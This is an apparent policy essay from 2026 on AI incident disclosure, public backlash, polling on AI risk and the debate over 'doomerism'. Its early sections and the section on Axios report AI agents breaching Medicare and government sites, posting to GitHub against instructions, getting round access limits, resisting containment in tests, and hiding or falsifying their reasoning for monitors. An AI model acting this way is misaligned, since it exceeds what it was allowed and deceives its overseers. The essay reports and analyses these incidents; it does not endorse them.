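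The severity of the Hugging Face attack also makes the comparison harder, because a large attack would have brought a strong reaction however it came out. Sam Altman said in late September that the attack was still the most serious example of unexpected behaviour his company had seen (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

Companies also choose what to disclose, and they may find it easiest to admit minor incidents. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) describes a July report in which OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had posted its results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, though it had been told to use the company's Slack. In October Anthropic reported cases in which its models had submitted real web forms or got around limits on their access to data, and said the impact was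 limited. If companies mostly volunteer incidents like these, they will seem to get credit for honesty when officials are really responding to the lack of harm.

Press attention varied too. A breach of Medicare, which Australians prize, was bound to make headlines there. Word choice can also make a minor event seem major. FBC News wrote that autonomous agents had "infiltrated" several American government sites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's. Keith reports that, according to OpenAI, the models had "unexpectedly interacted" with the commission's site and others, and had read only public information.

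Finally, the five cases aren't independent. The Hugging Face attack was the first to become public, and it led OpenAI to search its records, where it found the earlier Medicare breach. Later disclosures reached officials who were already alarmed. Albanese said after his trip that there had been dozens of cases of agents wrongly accessing information, none of which he had known about when he announced the Medicare breach. A government that keeps hearing of older incidents will reasonably suspect that there are more, and may suspect a cover-up, even if the company is reporting them as fast as it finds them.

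### When did the American inquiry begin?

The most serious official response in the United States is an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. It became public on 30 September, six days after Albanese's announcement. In *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, Walker (2026) linked the news to scrutiny of "previously undisclosed AI security incidents", so the inquiry could be read as a backlash against secrecy.

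Going by the reported dates, OpenAI's July admission about Hugging Face can't have set off the FTC inquiry, and neither can any later disclosure. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person with knowledge of the inquiry, who said the FTC took early steps before the July admission. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* dates the opening to the summer. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, put it "earlier this year", and Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) repeats a report that the inquiry had been under way for months. All of these fit a start in the early summer.

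The incidents may have made the FTC move faster. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for records of safety incidents and safeguards, privacy policies, and some marketing material. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and the agency confirmed them in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Anthropic received a demand even though it had revealed its own breaches, as did OpenAI, whose worst incident had come to light through the victim. This counts against the idea that officials go easier on companies that confess, at least at the stage of gathering evidence.

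OpenAI and Anthropic have been treated differently in other ways. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI at about the same time, but they accused it of breaking consumer-protection law, which a company can do without hiding an incident.

The FTC could still provide stronger evidence that secrecy causes a backlash. It enforces laws against deceptive practices, including misleading the public about what a product can do. If it found that a company had advertised its models as safe while hiding incidents that suggested otherwise, the concealment could itself be part of the offence. The company would then face harsher treatment under existing law, regardless of the public's mood.

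### What employees told Axios

On 24 November a different kind of secret came out, about what the companies fear their models could do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that, according to more than two dozen sources, the two companies had internal models far more powerful than any they had released. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several said their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

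OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Politicians reacted within the day. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the next year. Casar was reacting partly to the secrecy, since he wants the employees to testify in public. Schatz was reacting to the danger and might have said the same if the companies had published the information themselves. Casar had also backed a proposed ban on superintelligence, so his alarm is weak evidence that the leak changed anyone's mind.

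The report rests on anonymous sources, and outsiders can't test the models it describes. Some of what it describes was also already public. Both companies had shown off mathematical results from unreleased models, and METR had disclosed that Anthropic had several models in-house. The new information was how worried the staff were. If the companies follow the suggestion to keep their strongest models to themselves, the public will know less about what those models do. A later accident with one of them would then be a much better test of the backlash claim than anything that happened in 2026.

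### A cloud experiment in Alameda

A small climate science experiment is a clearer example, because it did almost no harm. On 2 April 2024, researchers led by the University of Washington began spraying a fine mist of sea salt from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. They were testing a sprayer that might one day be used for marine cloud brightening, which means making clouds over the sea reflect more sunlight. The test was far too small to affect the weather.

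The New York Times, which was there for the first spraying, reported that the organisers had kept the details of the experiment quiet because they feared critics would try to stop them. They meant the secrecy to be temporary and planned to let museum visitors watch the work. But the city learned of the experiment from the press, and in May it ordered a halt, saying the work breached the museum's lease. Consultants hired by the city then found no measurable health risk to residents, but in June the council still voted unanimously to refuse permission. Members were unhappy about the lack of notice, and there were also doubts about the project itself.

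Much of the reaction looks like *B*, because the test posed so little physical danger that *R* should have been small. But many people object to any deliberate change to the climate, however it is announced. Tennessee's legislature passed a ban on such work the day before the Alameda test began. Harvard University scientists had met the same hostility in 2021, when they planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment for a related technique. They announced the flight months ahead and had an independent advisory committee. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, partly because nobody had consulted it. The committee recommended a delay, and the flight never took place.

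The Swedish test was stopped even though its plan was public, so openness might not have saved the Alameda test either. But because of the secrecy, Alameda's council had a complaint that a clean health report couldn't resolve. The Swedish case also suggests that publishing a plan is not enough if the people most affected have had no say in it.

### When the disclosure itself misfires

Disclosure can also backfire, because frightening news can lead to measures that do little about what frightened people. Anthropic voluntarily revealed Mythos's abilities before releasing it, and Axios reports that the announcement pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. A company that saw this might decide to say less about its next model.

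In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues fear that a political backlash against the disruption AI causes will produce poorly reasoned policy, such as a broad ban on new data centres. Such a ban would not have prevented any of the incidents in the table, because the agents ran on computers that already existed. It would hold back hospitals and small firms that want to use today's AI, while the largest developers would keep the chips they have and could shift more of them from serving customers to research. The ban would slow the growth of computing power, so it would give something to people who want slower AI whatever the harm, but it would badly hurt everyone else.

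People disagree about which measures are misdirected. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* mentions Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal of a 20-year prison term for anyone caught developing superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology would call that panic, while someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone would consider it roughly what an informed public ought to demand.

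So far there has mostly been no backlash in Washington. The White House meeting on 29 September, held after a summer of alarming disclosures, produced a voluntary pledge and no movement towards new regulation.

Fist and colleagues still want developers to publish more about how far AI has automated their research, so that outside experts can study the trend before a crisis. They think rivals would learn little from most of this. They would legally require disclosure of only a few things, such as how companies manage risk, and would let companies report especially sensitive breakthroughs to the government alone. They also want Congress to give the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year and direct access to senior officials, so that someone in government can explain a disclosure to a minister or president the day it arrives. Australia lacked this in September. OpenAI's email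 offered the Medicare agency's security staff technical evidence and a briefing, but it took more than a week to reach the country's AI Safety Institute.

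## How do people respond to warnings about AI?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and most already thought so before the break-ins of summer 2026. In February, 63 per cent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent said the pace was about right, 2 per cent said it was too slow and 16 per cent weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked a similar question in late September, after the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's call for a slower pace. In that poll, 64 per cent said too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

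A summer of alarming news therefore seems to have changed few people's answers, though the comparison is rough because the two polls treated undecided people differently. Among those who gave Pew an opinion, 75 per cent already thought AI was moving too fast. As early as 2023, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up.

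Other attitudes have become more negative. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, based on polling by Bentley University and Gallup. Gallup (2026) notes that attitudes had improved for two years before this, and that young adults' views became less favourable by the most. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who think the government does too little to regulate AI rose from 69 per cent in April 2025 to 74 per cent in March 2026.

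### How wording changes the answer

Pollsters get different majorities by offering different choices. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a poll that had voters choose between caution and staying ahead of China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports one that had them choose between going slowly and rushing at the risk of mistakes, and few people would choose the second. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey that described the technology at length before asking about a pause. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked how much American leadership matters, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers both slowing down and competing.

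| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Axios Harris | 2025 | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance quickly despite errors? | 77% get it right, 23% advance quickly |
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | Support an immediate pause until safety is proven? | Just under two-thirds support it |
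| Pew | 22–28 June 2026; 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US leads the world in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 adults | Several questions on pace and competition | Most want to slow down; very few want a complete stop |

In the Fox poll, far more people favoured caution than competition with China. CBS News found that most people would slow AI down but also think America must develop it faster than China does. In 2025, Gallup similarly found that majorities favoured regulation, independent testing and shared rules among companies, but also wanted America to advance.

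The Future of Life Institute's result needs the most care. Respondents had just read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description wasn't one-sided, since it also said that supporters expect enormous benefits, but most voters haven't just read anything like it. Respondents could also support several policies at once, and regulating AI like software was more popular than the pause. The survey shows that many people would accept a pause, but it doesn't show that they would campaign for one.

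In the same survey, people who knew more about what AI can already do were more worried. Among the best informed, 79 per cent called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of the least informed. So ignorance doesn't explain the worry well, although worried people may simply read more about AI. Working with AI seems to have a different effect, since 52 per cent of people in AI jobs supported unrestricted development.

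### A common worry, but a low priority

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, 44 per cent of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy, while the economy ranked first with 84 per cent. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026).

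People are more likely to worry about other harms from AI than about extinction. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers and 65 per cent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Fewer people accept the strongest form of the warning. In a YouGov (2026) poll, about 22 per cent agreed with Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence.

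A politician can therefore agree that AI is moving too fast, do nothing about it and lose few votes. Campaigners for a slowdown already have the public's sympathy, but they still have the harder task of making people care about AI as much as about the price of groceries.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract from the harm AI already does, such as reproducing human prejudices. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants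 were still much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments are good evidence that people don't stop worrying about one risk when they worry about the other. But a government has limited money and time, and may have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Some critics also blame talk of extinction for the hype and investment around AI, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

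### Which words change people's minds?

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that describing AI in human terms had little or no effect on whether readers feared losing control of AI, trusted safety testing or thought AI was good for society. The researchers recruited Americans online between January and May 2026, compared their views before and after they read a packet of articles, and analysed the 815 who passed a comprehension test. Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or the systems that recommend films and products, written with or without human terms. For example, some participants read that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

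A fifth group of 97 people changed their views substantially after reading articles about catastrophic dangers, including one that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. So readers seem to respond a good deal to what an article says about the danger, and very little to whether it describes AI as if it were a person. But the researchers asked their questions straight after the reading, and with so few people, a percentage can be wrong by about ten points in either direction. They included this group to check that reading could change views at all, so they did not compare a blunt warning with a mild one.

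The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closer to that comparison. Each AI expert read one of four randomly assigned passages, including a summary of the dangers by Stuart Russell and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. But the passages differ in argument as well as tone, so even a clear difference between the groups couldn't show which tone works better.

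None of these experiments varied who gave the warning. The best substitute is Bryson Gillette's survey, which asked people whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. University researchers, international bodies, non-profit researchers and independent technology journalists rated well, and one person in five trusted nobody.

### The dispute over "doomerism"

Amodei warned against "doomerism" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, meaning both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI's risks. He thought some people had used off-putting language that recalled religion or science fiction, and had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thought this attitude led to a backlash.

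Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed that some alarmed people are unreasonable and sensational, but objected that Amodei used them to dismiss high estimates of the risk in general. Greenblatt puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over at around 40 per cent, mainly because he doubts that today's methods would work on systems far more capable than people. He wanted Amodei to answer that argument, not a simplified version.

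In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi calls the label an attack on people that avoids their arguments. He blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by economic and political interests. He also thinks that as time passed and nobody had died, people took this as proof that the danger was overblown. He complains that Amodei writes about "autonomy" where he could say "AI takeover" or "everyone dies", which makes it easy for reluctant readers not to listen. But Zvi doesn't defend every loud warning, and he thought at the time that the 2023 pause letter was a mistake.

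Experiments on readers could show whether stating the 40 per cent figure bluntly wins people over, but not whether the estimate is reasonable, which depends on evidence about AI. So far they give Amodei little support, since the catastrophic headlines and articles made people more worried. But readers who were alarmed at first may dismiss the subject within a year, and the experiments didn't follow them for that long. They also didn't test legislators, whose reaction matters most.

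Events can also change which demands sound extreme. In the same January essay, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but eight months later he was asking for a slower pace.

### False alarms and radical allies

Even an accurate warning often looks like a false alarm afterwards. If someone correctly gives each of ten dangers a 10 per cent chance, about nine of them won't happen. Research on tornadoes suggests that false alarms can lead to more deaths. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of America with a higher rate of false warnings. A rise of one standard deviation in that rate, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent.

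Warnings about AI are most likely to damage the speaker's credibility when they include dates. Amodei wrote in January that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though it might take much longer. Zvi, who gives it less than a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2027, worries that people will remember only the early date and decide that Amodei was foolish. A speaker can reduce this risk by giving a probability and saying what would change it, but a headline may leave both out.

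Campaigners also disagree about whether groups that demand a total ban help moderate groups or discredit them. The best evidence comes from other movements. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands did not have this effect. This evidence suggests that MIRI's lawful campaign for a worldwide halt would make little difference to support for more moderate groups.

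This is not an argument for extreme tactics, because in earlier experiments Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used them.

### Are the companies' warnings marketing?

Many people suspect that AI companies have ulterior motives for what they say. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 per cent thought the companies were encouraging AI use to gain power for themselves, although 71 per cent thought they were trying to advance science and medicine. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports a poll of 2,257 likely voters by Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group. Only 8 per cent of Democrats, 9 per cent of independents and 18 per cent of Republicans trusted the companies to give enough weight to safety.

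A warning can work as an advertisement, because a product that might escape human control must be powerful. It can also help a large company shut out small competitors by winning support for expensive rules. If a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.04 per cent of it, while one with $100 million pays 20 per cent. A law that applies only to the largest developers avoids this problem.

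Some of the companies' behaviour fits the suspicion. OpenAI called for regulation in 2023 while lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI rules, according to Vox. Zvi says Anthropic has used its preference for narrow regulation to argue against modest bills, including California's SB 1047. Amodei's September plan would also tighten export controls, which hold back Chinese competitors. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to dominate the market before selling shares to the public. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and the price rose on the day the company announced its delay.

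But Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell, that superhuman machines might end humanity. Bengio, who works for none of these companies, gives much the same warning. The employees who spoke anonymously to Axios in November sounded more frightened than their executives. If these warnings were a sales pitch, we would expect staff to be calmer in private, although Axios may have heard mainly from the most worried employees.

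Outlook India found no evidence that Amodei timed his September essay to Anthropic's share offering. The offering does give the company another reason to talk about danger, because companies that hide serious risks from investors can be punished under American securities law. Warnings in its financial filings are therefore weak evidence of either sincerity or marketing.

The companies have also made some sacrifices for caution. Anthropic delayed a training run and moved staff to safety work, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that OpenAI also put off its share offering, though the delay may have had other causes. Anthropic lost government business in February 2026, when it refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration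 told federal agencies to stop using its products. That dispute was about military use, so it shows that Anthropic will give up money for a principle but provides little evidence about its warnings of extinction.

A company can believe its own warning and still profit from it. Its motives matter most when nobody else can check its claims. When a company proposes a rule, the public can see who it would slow down. Amodei's support for a legal waiting period is better evidence of sincerity than his support for export controls, because the waiting period would also bind Anthropic.

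### What has publicity changed in politics?

The warnings since July 2026 have changed what American politicians say more than what the law requires. Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", later signed a voluntary accord with the industry and spoke of joint guardrails with China. Members of both parties proposed rules in Congress, but Pointer reported in October that none was likely to advance soon because lawmakers had left to campaign. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking for a federal law. Australia's parliament held its hearing because of a specific breach, so the general warnings only partly explain it.

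Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the September AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's record on AI. A candidate from either party could appeal to voters who think AI is developing too fast, but candidates have little reason to try because AI ranks low among voters' priorities.

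Data centres featured prominently in major election races, the Los Angeles Times reports. Pew found that 61 per cent of voters dislike it when politicians support building them nearby, and only 8 per cent like it. Even among Republican voters, the figures are 44 and 14 per cent. This gives politicians a reason to act against AI companies, but it isn't good evidence that warnings about superintelligence have worked. People may oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills. Stopping it in one town may also only move it to another.

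### Threats and violence

Fear of AI has also been linked to threats and violence against the people who build it. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that it connected to a man formerly involved with Stop AI, a protest group. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in the city. Police arrested a suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, and federal prosecutors alleged that he was carrying a document about the danger of AI wiping out humanity.

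Experiments on messages can't measure the risk that a warning will provoke violence. If one reader in a million reacted violently, a study of 10,800 people would almost certainly miss it, yet a warning that reached 50 million people would produce about 50 attackers. Amodei's objection to fatalism is strongest here, because someone who believes that disaster is certain and that no lawful action can prevent it has less reason to hold back. People who give high estimates of the chance of disaster can keep those estimates and still lower this risk by saying that elections, laws and treaties can change the outcome.
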